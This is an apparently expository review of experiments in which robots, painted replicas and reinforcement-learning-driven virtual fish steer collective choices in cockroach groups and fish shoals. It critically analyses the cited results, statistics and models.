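Setting $\beta$ to 1 makes a robot under a shelter count as one cockroach. Halloy and colleagues call the two equally attractive because both had the same amount of scent per square centimetre. In their measurements, a cockroach left the light shelter at a rate of 0.066 per second when alone, 0.041 with another cockroach and 0.057 with a robot. They describe the last two rates as close, but the robot reduced the leaving rate by only about a third as much as another cockroach did.

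If the departures are independent, a robot is clearly less effective than a cockroach at keeping another cockroach from leaving, and the 120 observed departures are too few to tell whether it has any effect. If the true value of $\beta$ were 1/3, four robots would hold a lone cockroach for about 48 seconds instead of 216.

The robots made up for this in other ways. The constants for a robot under a shelter differ from those for a cockroach, so the formula gives very different lengths of stay.

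| | Cockroach | Robot preferring light |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to find an empty shelter | 370 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Mean stay alone, preferred shelter | 13 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Mean stay alone, other shelter | 10 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Mean stay with four others, preferred shelter | 4.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Mean stay with four others, other shelter | 3.6 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

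A robot entered shelters about three and a half times as fast as a cockroach and, once inside, stayed several times as long. It also had a stronger preference, leaving its less preferred shelter 2.7 times as fast as its preferred one, while a cockroach leaves the light shelter about a quarter faster than the dark one. A value of 1 for $\beta$ means that a robot and a cockroach count equally while both are under the shelter, but the robots were under it for far more of the time. Halloy and colleagues accurately describe the change between the two experiments as a swap of the robots' responses to darkness, but the swap did not make the robots equivalent to cockroaches with the opposite preference.

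At the start of a trial, before any cluster has formed, each member's rates of entering shelters and of leaving them when alone give a rough estimate of how much time it spends under each shelter. A robot would spend about 43% of its time under the light shelter and 16% under the dark one, while a cockroach would spend about 3% under each. A group of twelve cockroaches and four robots would therefore average about two members under the light shelter and one under the dark one.

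If the robots were replaced with four cockroaches that liked light exactly as much as the others like darkness, there would be fewer than one member on average under the two shelters combined, with slightly more in the dark one. The robots' early advantage for the light shelter came almost entirely from their persistence and stronger preference.

Early advantages seem to last among cockroaches. In *Emergence and retention of a collective memory in cockroaches*, the experimenters let groups settle and then swapped the lighting, so that the dark shelter became the light one. Large clusters that had already formed in the originally dark shelter stayed there, but lone animals and small clusters did not. A robot that settles early and stays put is well placed to determine where the large cluster forms.

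The number of robots still matters. According to the formula, a lone cockroach stays for 36 seconds with one robot and 216 seconds with four, so four times the robots have six times the effect. But the experiment used only one number of robots and one level of persistence, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Researchers could separate them by giving the robots the cockroaches' own rates of entering and leaving and changing only the robots' preference, but Halloy and colleagues don't report such a test. Without it, we know that a quarter of the group was enough when the robots were unusually persistent, but not how many dissenting cockroaches it would take.

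### A robot that never moves

In a preliminary test, Halloy and colleagues used the most persistent robots possible, ones that stayed motionless. They put a scented robot under one shelter and an unscented one under the other, then released ten cockroaches. In more than 66% of the 24 trials, at least 80% of the insects ended up with the scented robot. Clusters formed around it from the start of the trial.

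In this test, a single scented robot had a strong effect on a group of ten cockroaches. In the experiment with identical shelters, groups without robots made a clear choice in two thirds of trials and chose either shelter about equally often, so a given shelter won about a third of the time. The scented robot's shelter won in two thirds of trials, about double that rate, although these groups were smaller. But the unscented robot may have contributed. The supplement describes it as ignored in this test, but also reports that a moving unscented robot stopped clusters from forming and kept insects and robots apart. If the cockroaches were avoiding the unscented robot's shelter, the comparison overstates the scented robot's effect.

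Halloy and colleagues don't regard this as collective decision-making shared with a machine, because a person decided where the robot sat. That distinction is fair, but having robots take part in the decision had a drawback, since the moving robots followed the cockroaches into the dark shelter in nine of 22 decisions. If the only goal had been to fill the light shelter, a scented object fixed to the floor might have worked better.

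Besides $\beta$, the weight of robots in the cockroaches' decisions, the model contains $\gamma$, the weight of cockroaches in the robots' decisions. In the simulations, the two populations could separate, with most robots under one shelter and most cockroaches under the other, only when both weights were small. If the cockroaches respond strongly to the robots, they settle where the robots are, and if only the robots respond strongly, they settle where the cockroaches are. A robot that responds weakly to the cockroaches can therefore still keep its followers as long as its scent is good, but one that the cockroaches ignore can at best join them. Halloy and colleagues mention these simulations without showing them, but the segregation around unscented robots is consistent with the result.

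### Robots without cockroaches

Testing a group of only robots can show whether such simple rules are enough to produce a collective choice. Garnier, Jost and colleagues ran this test in *Collective Decision-Making by a Group of Cockroach-Like Robots*, as part of the same European project, Leurre (French for "lure"). Young German cockroaches stop more often near others that have stopped, and are slower to leave a larger cluster. The researchers programmed these rules into Alice robots, cubes about two centimetres wide that count their neighbours by infrared light.

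The team first let groups of 10 or 20 robots cluster in an empty arena, ten times for each group size. The clusters grew much as they did among cockroaches. The team then hung two identical dark shelters above the arena, allowed the robots to stop only beneath them, and ran 20 one-hour trials with ten robots. On average, 75.5% of the robots ended up under one shelter, and the preferred shelter varied from trial to trial. If each robot had chosen independently, most trials would have ended near an even split.

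They also changed the size of one shelter. When only one shelter could hold the whole group, 68% of the robots gathered under it. When both were big enough, about 70% still gathered under the larger one, although in some trials more gathered under the smaller. The robots could not measure the shelters, but they came across the larger one more often as they wandered, and they tended to stay where others had gathered. A later account of this work, *Self-Organized Aggregation Triggers Collective Decision Making in a Group of Cockroach-Like Robots*, adds that the outcome depends on the space available, the number of robots and how often they run into the shelters.

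This study replicated the mechanism with another species' rules and another type of machine, but it did not replicate the steering, since no insects were present and no minority tried to pull the group anywhere. It does make the explanation for the mixed groups more believable, because a preference for company that grows with cluster size was enough to produce a shared choice without anything else a cockroach might know or do.

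### Other minorities and larger groups

Nobody seems to have repeated the steering experiment with live cockroaches and a different number of robots. The closest experiment used minorities of live cockroaches instead of robots. In *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach* (2021), Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues offered groups of ten young American cockroaches two equally dark shelters, one of which smelled of peanut butter. Cockroaches normally like the smell, but the team used mild electric shocks to train some of them out of this preference. They then tested groups with ten, four or no untrained animals.

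After a day, almost every group had gathered under a single shelter. The scented shelter was chosen by 12 of 15 groups of untrained animals and by 7 of 19 groups in which all ten were trained. Of the groups with four untrained and six trained animals, 33 reached agreement, and 21 of those chose the scented shelter. The minority of four thus raised the scented shelter's share from 37% to 64%, most of the way to the 80% in untrained groups. A Fisher exact test comparing the mixed and fully trained groups that agreed gives p ≈ 0.09, so the evidence is about as strong as in the robot experiment.

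The untrained minority again had an advantage partly because it found shelter faster. The trained cockroaches had learned to spend more time in the open, and in the model that best fitted the experiment, an untrained cockroach found a shelter 2.7 times as fast as a trained one. Untrained cockroaches were therefore more often already in the shelter when others arrived. Calvo Martín and colleagues themselves make the comparison with Halloy's robots.

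Their simulations covered every mixture from zero to ten untrained animals. Groups clearly favoured the odourless shelter only when fewer than 20% of their members were untrained, so two untrained animals in ten were enough to prevent this. That is a smaller share than four robots in sixteen, but the majority here had a weaker preference to overcome. The trained animals' lean towards the odourless shelter was not statistically significant, whereas the cockroaches in the robot experiment chose the dark in 16 decisions out of 22.

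In the same simulations, agreement was most common in groups of 10 to 15. Smaller groups often failed to settle, and in larger ones enough animals gathered under each shelter to keep both clusters together. The theory paper *How many more is different?* (2025) finds a minimum group size for agreement in a simpler model, where every animal is always under one of two shelters. Groups below that size split evenly between the shelters. The model's rates of leaving a shelter come from experiments that offered two identical shelters to cockroach groups of various sizes.

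The group's choice also depends on shelter size. *Automated optimization of multilevel models of collective behaviour* (Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy, 2022) simulated the shelter choice for groups of 50, using the equations from the original experiment. The simulated American cockroaches gathered under one shelter only if each shelter had room for at least about 80% of the group. With less room they split evenly, leaving no joint decision for a robot to influence. The shelters in the 2007 experiment held about 30 insects each, more than enough for the groups of 16.

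Cazenille and colleagues then tried to steer the simulated groups with robots, adjusting the robots' settings by hand. Their preliminary results suggest that five robots in a group of 50 may be too few. If so, robots would need to make up more than a tenth of a group that size in this model, where a quarter was enough for a group of 16. But the researchers had not yet searched systematically for the best settings, and five robots might have been enough with better ones.

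## Robots and replicas inside fish shoals

A robot has less time to influence a shoal of fish than a group of cockroaches. Cockroaches rest under a shelter for minutes or hours, so others can gather around a robot that stays there. A shoal keeps moving, can make a choice within seconds, and can leave an unconvincing robot behind. But fish judge one another largely by sight, so a painted cast moved by a line or a magnet can work as a lure. Many of the experiments used replicas that did not respond to the fish, and these give the most direct evidence of how many artificial members a shoal will follow.

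### How many replicas sticklebacks follow

In *Quorum decision-making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals* (2008), Ward, Sumpter and colleagues let one, two, four or eight three-spined sticklebacks choose between the arms of a Y-shaped maze, each ending in an identical shaded refuge. They cast replicas in resin from a four-centimetre stickleback, painted them and threaded them onto lines. To start a trial, they lifted the box holding the live fish, and a motor towed the replicas towards a refuge at one body length per second. They ran each treatment twenty times.

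One replica was enough to lead a single fish or a pair. Groups of four and eight had no statistically clear tendency to follow one replica, but they did follow two (p = 0.003 for groups of eight). When equal numbers of replicas went left and right, most groups went one way together, so the fish were responding to one another as well as to the replicas.

The threshold between one replica and two is probably less sharp than it looks. Ward and colleagues judged each treatment by a single fish per trial, picked at random beforehand. This avoids treating fish that copy one another as independent evidence, but it leaves only twenty data points, and at least 15 of the 20 fish must go the replica's way for the result to be significant. If a lone replica drew two thirds of the fish in groups of eight, a test on twenty fish would usually miss the effect. The tendency to follow a single replica weakened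 as groups grew, so a lone replica may still influence a shoal of eight weakly.

The 2008 experiment also came with a model of how each fish decides. In each short time step, an undecided fish goes right with probability

$$p_R = a + (m - a)\,\frac{R^k}{U^k + L^k + R^k}$$

where $R$ and $L$ are the numbers that have recently gone right and left, replicas included, and $U$ is the number still undecided. The constant $a$, about 0.008, is the chance of setting off with nobody to follow, and $m$, set at 0.45, is the highest the probability can go. The steepness $k$ came out at 3.2. A model with $k = 1$, in which fish respond in simple proportion to what others do, fitted badly.

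Undecided fish act as a brake because $U$ is in the denominator. The formula gives the chance that the first fish to choose goes the same way as the replicas:

| Live fish in the group | One replica | Two replicas | Three replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 62% | 87% | 94% |
| 8 | 52% | 62% | 77% |

One replica among four fish and two among eight both make up a fifth of the group, and the first fish to choose a direction responds to them equally. If that fish goes the opposite way from the replica in the smaller group, one has gone each way and the replica's influence is gone. In the larger group, two have gone one way and only one the other, so the replicas still have an influence. The number of replicas therefore matters as well as their share, which may be why two replicas among eight fish had a clear effect and one among four did not.

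Tapeworms make sticklebacks bolder, so infected fish provide a natural version of the same test. *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* reports that healthy sticklebacks responded differently to a simulated bird attack when infected companions outnumbered them. The estimated steepness of the response was 3.5 for escaping and 3.1 for time spent in the dangerous zone, close to the 3.2 for painted resin replicas. This is some evidence that fish respond to the number of replicas much as they do to the number of live dissenters.

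### Past a predator

A fish risks nothing by following a replica to a safe refuge. To make following seem dangerous, Ward and colleagues placed a 20 cm model perch, a natural predator of sticklebacks, in one arm of the maze. Without replicas, only one of 20 lone fish swam past it, and groups avoided it too.

When one replica swam past the perch, lone fish followed. Pairs had no clear tendency, and groups of four and eight mostly took the safe arm. With two or more replicas, pairs went past the perch about 80% of the time, and groups of four or eight did so 30–40% of the time. Two replicas made a rare mistake common among groups of eight, though they never led most of the shoal past the perch. This counts as steering, though an experimenter who looked only for majorities would have missed it.

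The fitted steepness was again between 2 and 4. The main difference was how long a companion's choice influenced the other fish. Without a predator, the model fitted best when fish took account of everyone who had moved in the last 40 time steps, which is longer than a simulated group usually needed to finish choosing. With a predator, it fitted best when they took account of only the last five to ten steps. Robots that try to lead a group into danger may therefore need to set off at nearly the same time, because otherwise the first robot's move will no longer influence the fish when the next one goes.

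Ward and colleagues argue that a quorum response protects fish from copying one another's errors. If each fish picks the dangerous arm 5% of the time, two fish choosing independently will both pick it in only about 1 in 400 trials, so a fish that waits for two live companions will rarely be misled. But two replicas on the same line do not move independently, because one motor pulls them both. Coordinated robots can exploit this, since fish respond to how many others have moved and cannot tell whether those others decided separately.

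### When each side has a leader

Sumpter, Krause and colleagues (2008), in *Consensus decision making by fish*, placed one replica on each side and made one of the two larger, plumper or less spotty, traits that sticklebacks take as signs of health. The replicas were photographs taped to both faces of a glass slide. Science News' *Schools make fish smarter* reports that slightly more than half of lone fish followed the healthier-looking replica, compared with 80% of fish in groups of eight.

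Larger groups were more sensitive to a replica's appearance but less likely to follow a single replica moving on its own. The same positive feedback explains both. When one replica moves and the rest of the group stays put, the undecided fish keep one another from following. When each side has a leader, a slight preference among the first few fish gives one side more followers, and the other fish join them. This sometimes led the group to the wrong side. *Fish choose their leaders by consensus* (2008) reports that all the fish, or all but one, followed the less attractive replica in a substantial minority of trials.

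A robot fish that seems nearly as good as a real fish when tested with single animals might still lose most contests against a real leader in a shoal, because the shoal magnifies the difference.

### Robofish

*Introducing Robofish* (2010), a University of Leeds announcement, describes a replica fish moved by a computer-controlled drive instead of a line, which let it leave a refuge and make sharp turns in open water. A Leeds team led by Jolyon Faria made it from painted plaster in the shape of a stickleback, with an acetate fin. Robofish still used open-loop control, meaning that it followed a fixed route regardless of what the real fish did, and it moved slightly faster than a real fish would swim. The team tested it with single sticklebacks and with groups of ten.

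Single fish left the refuge much sooner with Robofish than on their own. Groups of ten left quickly even without it, so that test doesn't show whether the robot can steer a group. But when Robofish made a 90-degree turn, both single fish and groups of ten turned with it. One robot among ten fish is about 9% of the group, a smaller share than the single replica in the maze, which groups of eight followed only weakly.

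The two tasks differ, though, in how much a fish commits to by following. In the maze, the fish start together in the middle and have to choose one of two places. Robofish turned when the fish were already swimming with it, so following committed them to very little. Faria also suggested that the robot came across as bold, because it moved fast, never stopped and tended to be at the front or edge of the shoal.

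The robot's influence faded after the first half hour in the tank. By then the fish had got used to the tank and were exploring it separately, so they also shoaled less with one another. A robot that relies on animals' tendency to seek company loses influence when that tendency weakens, however well it imitates them.

Faria's team also measured which fish turned first. It was usually the robot's nearest neighbour, whether that fish was 9 cm or 33 cm away. The robot's influence seems to depend much more on being a fish's closest neighbour than on the distance between them. If so, a robot can lead a loosely spaced group without crowding it.

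### A lure worth following

Most later work on robots in shoals used zebrafish, which are small, sociable and easy to keep, and much of it used the same arena. In *Follow the dummy*, Bonnet, Halloy and Mondada built a ring-shaped corridor 10 cm wide, in which fish can swim only clockwise or counterclockwise. Undisturbed shoals swim each way about half the time, so a lasting bias towards a robot's direction is easy to see.

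Bonnet and his co-authors used a motorised arm under the tank to drive a lure round the ring at 12 cm per second, compared with an average of about 8 cm per second for zebrafish there. They chose the higher speed because a zebrafish tends to speed up when it leaves the group and may draw others with it. The lure was about one and a half times as long as a zebrafish and contained a small motor that could beat its soft tail five times a second.

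A lure circling steadily among five fish shifted their direction whether its motor was silent or running, so the noise did not cause the shift. The team then tested the lure with and without a beating tail and zebrafish stripes, running six half-hour trials of each combination. The beating tail significantly changed how much the fish swam in the lure's direction, by around five percentage points. The stripes made hardly any difference.

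When the lure's tail was beating, the fish that stayed closer to it also swam in its direction most often, which the team took as a sign of attraction rather than fear. That seems plausible, but the two are hard to tell apart in a ring, because a large object coming up from behind at one and a half times a fish's speed would make a frightened fish swim in the same direction as an attracted one.

BCS's *Robofish becomes school teacher* (2012) reports that researchers at the Polytechnic Institute of New York University got golden shiners to follow a robot by adjusting its tail-beat frequency and the speed of the water. The news item describes a whole school, but the experiment, by Stefano Marras and Maurizio Porfiri, paired the robot with individual fish. It is therefore evidence about what attracts a shiner, not about how many robots it takes to lead a shoal.

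Bonnet and his co-authors chose shoals of five fish as a compromise. In preliminary trials, smaller shoals stayed tightly together but often froze, and seldom had a member that took an interest in the lure. In larger shoals, the lure affected individuals more, but the group held together less. They chose five partly because lures work at that size, so the results from this arena may not carry over to a shoal of fifty.

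### Three robots and three zebrafish

The lure on the arm could not respond to the fish. In *Closed-loop interactions between a shoal of zebrafish and a group of robotic fish* (Bonnet, Gribovskiy and colleagues, 2018), small wheeled robots under the tank each pulled a soft 4.5 cm lure by magnet. Cameras tracked the fish, and every second a computer worked out which way most of them were going. The researchers compared groups of six zebrafish with groups of three zebrafish and three robots, in eight half-hour trials of each kind.

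In one condition, the robots copied the direction of the majority of the fish. The fish split their time about evenly between the two directions, as six fish do on their own, so the robots had joined the shoal without changing its choices.

In another condition, the robots swam in a fixed direction whatever the fish did. This time the fish swam in the robots' direction significantly more often than the control fish did. The robots kept to their shared direction about 95% of the time, and collisions accounted for the rest. The effect stayed about the same over the half hour, whereas Robofish's influence on sticklebacks had faded by then. The effect may have lasted because the fish had nothing else to do in the corridor and nowhere to go that the robots didn't also pass.

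The team also tried to set the robots against a preference. They placed a rotating drum of black and white stripes behind the inner wall, and six fish on their own then swam against the drum's rotation about 60% of the time. Three robots with a fixed course did not significantly change the direction of the three fish swimming with them. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that robots have less influence when the surroundings already lead the fish to favor one direction. But the paper's account of this test is inconsistent. It describes the robots as swimming against the rotation to oppose the fish's preference, but the control fish also preferred to swim against the rotation. If both descriptions are right, the test provides little evidence about whether robots can overcome a preference.

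In the same striped ring, three fish swimming with robots that only followed came closer to an even split between the two directions than six control fish did. Bonnet and colleagues take this as a sign that a robot gains influence by adapting to the shoal. Two other things could also explain the result. Three fish may amplify a faint preference for one direction less than six do, and the robots turned more slowly than the fish, which sometimes left the robots swimming the wrong way. Neither would be useful influence, since a robot that only follows has no direction of its own to promote.

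### Obeying, imposing and alternating

Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal of zebrafish*, went back to the plain ring and compared three ways of controlling one robot among five fish. They ran ten half-hour trials of each, and ten more with six fish and no robot.

The obeying robot always headed for the spot where the fish were densest. The imposing robot swam clockwise throughout. The alternating robot did some of both. Four times a second, it worked out which way its neighbours were heading, giving more weight to those close by and to those in front. It then joined them with probability

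$$P = 0.95\left(1 - \frac{1}{(n+1)^4}\right)$$

and otherwise went the opposite way. Here $n$ is the number of fish ahead of the robot or level with it. With one such fish, $P$ is 0.89, and with five it is almost 0.95. If the only fish nearby are behind the robot, $P$ is zero, so a robot that has pulled ahead of the shoal always turns back into it. Even surrounded by fish, a robot that goes against them with a 5% chance every quarter of a second does so about twelve times a minute. Zebrafish shoals in this ring turn round about that often without any help.

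| Group | Average angle between members | Shoal turns per minute | Runs in which the robot was best at starting turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fish | 35° | 12.4 | – |
| Five fish, obeying robot | 65° | 8.3 | 2 of 10 |
| Five fish, imposing robot | 59° | 7.9 | The robot never turned |
| Five fish, alternating robot | 51° | 11.9 | 7 of 10 |

The obeying robot fit in poorly, even though it did what the shoal did. The group was most spread out with this robot, and turned about a third less often than a shoal without a robot. Papaspyros and colleagues suspect that the robot looked too aggressive because it headed straight for the densest point of the shoal.

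The alternating robot changed the shoal least. The number of turns was practically the same as without a robot. The evidence on spacing was weaker. Spacing did not differ significantly from that of six fish (p ≈ 0.07), but it also did not differ significantly from the spacing with the other two robots (p ≈ 0.22 and 0.53), although the paper describes those differences as significant.

By chance, one member of a group of six would be the best at starting turns in one or two runs out of ten, so the robot's seven is well above chance. But the robot tried to turn the group about as often as the whole shoal normally turns, so its result may partly reflect how often it tried.

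The imposing robot had the clearest effect on direction. With it, the shoal went clockwise about 65% of the time, which Papaspyros and colleagues describe as similar to the earlier result with three robots and three fish. If the 65% includes the robot itself, the five fish went its way only about 58% of the time. (The fish runs in Schmickl and colleagues come from this work in the ring, so they are not a further replication.)

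One robot in a group of six did about as well as three, which is odd. If the fish simply copied a random member of the group and occasionally reversed on their own, just often enough for one committed robot to bring them to 65%, then three robots among three fish would bring them to 78%. The extra robots may have added little, perhaps because the fish were partly ignoring all of them. However, this comparison rests on a remark rather than a matched experiment, and the robots in the two studies did not behave identically.

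Papaspyros and colleagues also measured influence with transfer entropy, which is how much one animal's past direction helps to predict another's next direction, beyond what the second animal's own past predicts. With the alternating robot, the flow of information between members was close to that in a normal shoal. The imposing robot scored far lower than a randomly chosen fish. This is weak evidence that it had little influence, because an agent that never changes direction sends a constant signal, which carries no information by this measure, however many fish follow it. Transfer entropy can therefore show that a robot takes part in the mutual influence within a shoal, but it cannot measure how strongly a committed agent influences the others.

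### The price of being accepted

Papaspyros and colleagues conclude that a robot has to both influence the fish and respond to them to become part of the shoal. The experiment supports this, but it does not show whether such a robot steers better. The alternating robot started many turns in both directions and had no preferred direction. The imposing robot got the shoal to favour its preferred direction, but it also loosened the shoal and made it turn less.

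In the terms of the movement models, the obeying robot gives its own goal no weight and the imposing robot gives it full weight. The ring experiments lack the informed minority in between, a robot that usually goes along with the fish but reverses more readily when they are swimming the wrong way. The alternating programme could do this with a small change, if its 5% chance of going against the shoal depended on which way the shoal is swimming. Papaspyros and colleagues tuned their settings by hand and suggest using machine learning instead, which would also make it easier to search for such a compromise.

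The team also reused fish between trials. It had 60 zebrafish to fill 210 places across 40 trials of five or six fish, so each fish took part in three or four trials on average. No fish took part twice in a day, and the team ran the programmes in random order, which should keep the comparison between them fair. But fish that had already met an overbearing robot might respond differently to the next one, and the experiment does not show whether they became easier or harder to lead.

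### Changing where a shoal spends its time

*Strategies to modulate zebrafish collective dynamics with a closed-loop biomimetic robotic system* (Chemtob, Cazenille and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a robot can get a shoal to use one place more than another, in a more natural setting than the ring. The setup was two square rooms, 35 cm across, joined by a corridor. Groups of four zebrafish swam with one or two robots, in ten 15-minute trials of each strategy. Five fish without a robot spent equal time in the two rooms.

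The first robot was designed to lead. It waited until at least three of the four fish were in the room with it, circled for a second, and set off through the corridor. Six seconds later it checked whether at least three fish had followed. If not, it went back for them. In seven of ten trials, it started more group departures than any one fish, and in the other three it came second.

The robot's success rate per attempt was similar to that of the zebrafish. For both the fish and the robot, the number of successful departures rose in line with the number of attempts. Zebrafish that lead often are those that try often, and a robot can keep trying without getting tired or distracted.

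Then the team had the robot lead the fish only towards one target room. It succeeded in all but one of the groups, but the fish spent no more time there than in the other room. They kept following the robot in and then leaving on their own. Chemtob and colleagues suggest that zebrafish move between rooms so often that the robot was mostly starting trips the fish were about to make anyway.

The strategy that worked was simpler. The robot swam like a zebrafish but never left the target room.

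| Robots with four fish | Median share of time in the target room | Median share of time in the other room | Difference between rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, leading towards the target | No clear difference | No clear difference | p = 0.33 |
| One, staying in the target | 45% | 31% | p = 0.03 |
| Two, both staying in the target | 63% | 18% | p = 0.005 |
| One leading and one staying | Similar to one staying | Similar to one staying | p = 0.04 |

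The fish spent the remaining time in the corridor. A robot that stays in one room makes fish slower to leave it, and over fifteen minutes these delays add up in a way that extra arrivals do not. The cockroach robots also worked by delaying departures.

With one staying robot, the results varied widely, and some groups spent as little as 30% of their time in the target room. With two, the difference in time spent between the rooms roughly tripled, and the groups behaved more alike. This is the best evidence in zebrafish that a second robot helps, and it fits the stickleback results, where two replicas moved groups that one could barely influence. But each condition had only ten trials, and the team tested each strategy against an even split between the rooms, not against the other strategies. The second robot also raised the artificial share of the group from a fifth to a third, so the test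 can't separate the effect of the number of robots from the effect of their share.

The team also did not test single fish with a staying robot, so each zebrafish may have lingered because of the lure alone or because the other fish were lingering too. In the maze, the sticklebacks tended to go the same way even when the replicas were evenly matched, which showed that they influenced one another. The zebrafish experiment has no comparable evidence.

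The staying robot also complicates the idea that a robot must choose between acceptance and influence. It always stayed in the same room, but otherwise swam by a model of zebrafish movement that took account of the fish around it. A robot in the ring that never changes direction has to swim against the fish whenever they go the other way, whereas a robot that stays in one of two rooms can let the fish leave and still be there, behaving like any other zebrafish, when they come back.

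Adding the leading robot to the staying one left the shoal's preference for the target room about as strong as with the staying robot alone, and the trials varied more. Chemtob and colleagues think the leading robot disturbed the fish because it moved less fluidly than they did, so a second robot can make a shoal harder to steer if it does the wrong job.

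## Trained controllers and virtual fish

People wrote the rules for the zebrafish robots and adjusted the settings by hand. A computer can instead find a controller by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the outcome is closer to what the experimenter wants. With repetition, the agent learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation and favours those that earn more reward in the long run. For steering fish, the situation is the positions of the shoal and the lure, the action is the lure's next move, and the reward depends on whether the shoal is moving the right way.

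Training an agent on live fish would take too long. One recent policy took about a million steps to learn, which would take two weeks of non-stop swimming at the pace of the live experiment. Researchers therefore train the agent on simulated fish and then transfer the policy to live ones. For this to work, the simulated fish have to react to the agent. Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy (2018), in *Evolutionary optimisation of neural network models for fish collective behaviours*, trained neural networks to act as a fifth zebrafish, but the other four were recordings of real fish, which swam the same way whatever the network did. A network trained this way can learn to blend in with a shoal but not to steer it.

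### A shoal simulated as a single point

In *Controlling Fish Schools via Reinforcement Learning of Virtual Fish Movement*, Nishii and Kawashima (2026) trained an agent to steer fish schools using virtual fish, which are images of fish on a screen behind the tank. Unlike robots, images don't break down, and they can make any movement the policy selects. The work is Yusuke Nishii's 2018 bachelor's thesis, which appeared in English only in 2026.

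The simulated shoal was a single point that picked a new destination every few seconds. If the virtual fish were less than about a third of the tank's width away, the point headed for them with some probability, and otherwise it wandered a short way at random. The obvious best strategy is to keep the virtual fish just ahead of the shoal, on the side toward the target, without going out of range. With enough training, the learned policies scored as well as a handwritten rule that did this, even when the simulated shoal ignored the virtual fish 60% of the time.

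Nishii and Kawashima then trained the agent for another 30 minutes with three live rummy-nose tetras, a strongly shoaling species, and tested it for 15 minutes. Four virtual fish moved as one unit. On a scale from 0 at the left end of the tank to 1 at the right, the shoal's average position was 0.36 when the agent was steering left and 0.53 when it was steering right, a difference of 0.17. The difference was 0.10 when the images went to the target end and stayed there, and almost zero with no images.

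The thesis reports very small p-values, but they were calculated as if every second of swimming were independent evidence, and all of the data came from one group of three fish. Nishii and Kawashima also didn't test the handwritten rule on live fish. They showed that the learned policy did better than a crude rule, but a sensible rule might have done as well as the learned policy.

### A reward for staying close and moving on

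In the thesis, the reward depended only on where the shoal was. Tetras wander, so the agent could collect reward when the shoal happened to swim to the target by itself. Shibayama and Kawashima (2026), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Closed-loop Guidance of Fish Schools*, replaced it with a reward that has two parts:

$$r = 0.3\,(1 - \sqrt{2}\,d) + 0.7\,(1 - 2\,|x - x_{\text{target}}|)$$

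Here $d$ is the distance from the agent to the centre of the shoal, $x$ is the agent's position along the tank, from 0 to 1, and $x_{\text{target}}$ is 0 or 1, depending on which end is the target. Each bracket runs from −1 to 1. The first rewards staying close to the shoal and the second moving toward the target, so the agent earns the maximum only when it and the shoal are both at the target end.

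At any single moment, this reward favours running ahead of the shoal. An agent that moves a further tenth of the tank's width ahead loses 0.04 on the first part of the reward and gains 0.14 on the second. Going back for the shoal increases the reward only later. An agent at the target end earns about 0.79 per step if the shoal is half a tank away and 1 if the shoal is beside it, so an agent that plans for the long run can learn to go back for the fish.

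Shibayama and Kawashima again modeled the shoal as a single point that ignored the agent 60% of the time. They tried five reward weights for staying close, from 0.1 to 0.9, with ten training runs for each. Only a weight of 0.3 did better than the old reward, and that advantage disappeared when the simulated shoal always responded. They then ran the trained policy on live tetras without further learning.

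The trained agent behaved much as the reward suggests. When it was close to the live shoal, it moved toward the target. When the gap grew to about 0.3 on the tank's scale, it turned back. In more than 95% of the steps where it was that far away, it was ahead of the fish. The agent acted as the informed minority that was missing from the zebrafish ring. The distance at which it turned back matches the range at which the simulated shoal stops responding, but the experiment didn't measure whether live tetras stop responding at the same distance.

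### More live fish, weaker steering

Shibayama and Kawashima confined the tetras to a strip of water 39 cm wide and 4 cm from front to back. A camera tracked the fish, and the agent made a decision every 1.2 seconds. Each trial lasted 18 minutes, and the target switched ends every 1.8 minutes. The guidance score is 0 if the shoal's average position doesn't depend on the target and 1 if the shoal is always at the target end.

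They first used groups of three to find out which images work. The score was 0.17 on a white background, 0.14 on grey and 0.02 on black. Images 1.5 times the length of a real fish scored 0.17, life-sized ones 0.10, and small ones 0.02. The fish saw the images from at least 47 mm away, so the larger size may have partly made up for the distance.

In these trials the single "agent" was a diamond of four fish images that moved together. The images outnumbered the live fish when there were only three live fish. The main experiment used five or eight live fish and compared the diamond with two or three independent agents, which each controlled one image and followed the nearest cluster of fish.

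| Live fish | Agents | Images on screen | Images as a share of all fish in view | Guidance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 57% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 44% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 38% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 33% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 27% | 0.06 |

Every score is reliably above zero, so the virtual fish did steer the shoals, but the effect is small. A score of 0.12 means the shoal's centre was on average 23 mm, or 6% of the tank's width, from the middle on the target's side. A score of 0.07 means 14 mm. Both distances are shorter than the fish, which were 35 mm long. Groups of five with the diamond spent 26% of their time in the target end of the tank and 10% in the opposite end. For groups of eight, the figures were 21% and 11%. Each end covered 30% of the tank's width.

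The thesis result also converts to 0.17 on this scale, the same as the newer system's score with three fish. The comparison is loose because the tanks and screens differed, but it gives no sign that the more advanced algorithm steered live fish better. Shibayama and Kawashima also didn't test images that stay at the target end, which scored 0.10 in the thesis.

Two or three independent agents did no better than one, but this doesn't show that extra virtual fish are useless, because the single agent controlled the most images, arranged in a diamond. The independent agents also hardly moved together. Each headed for the target on about 55% of steps, as often as the diamond did, but had learned its policy alone and had no information about the others. Sticklebacks followed replicas that one motor pulled along together, and a few images that set off at different times may be a much weaker signal.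 Comparing four independent images with the diamond would have tested coordination, but the experiment had no such condition.

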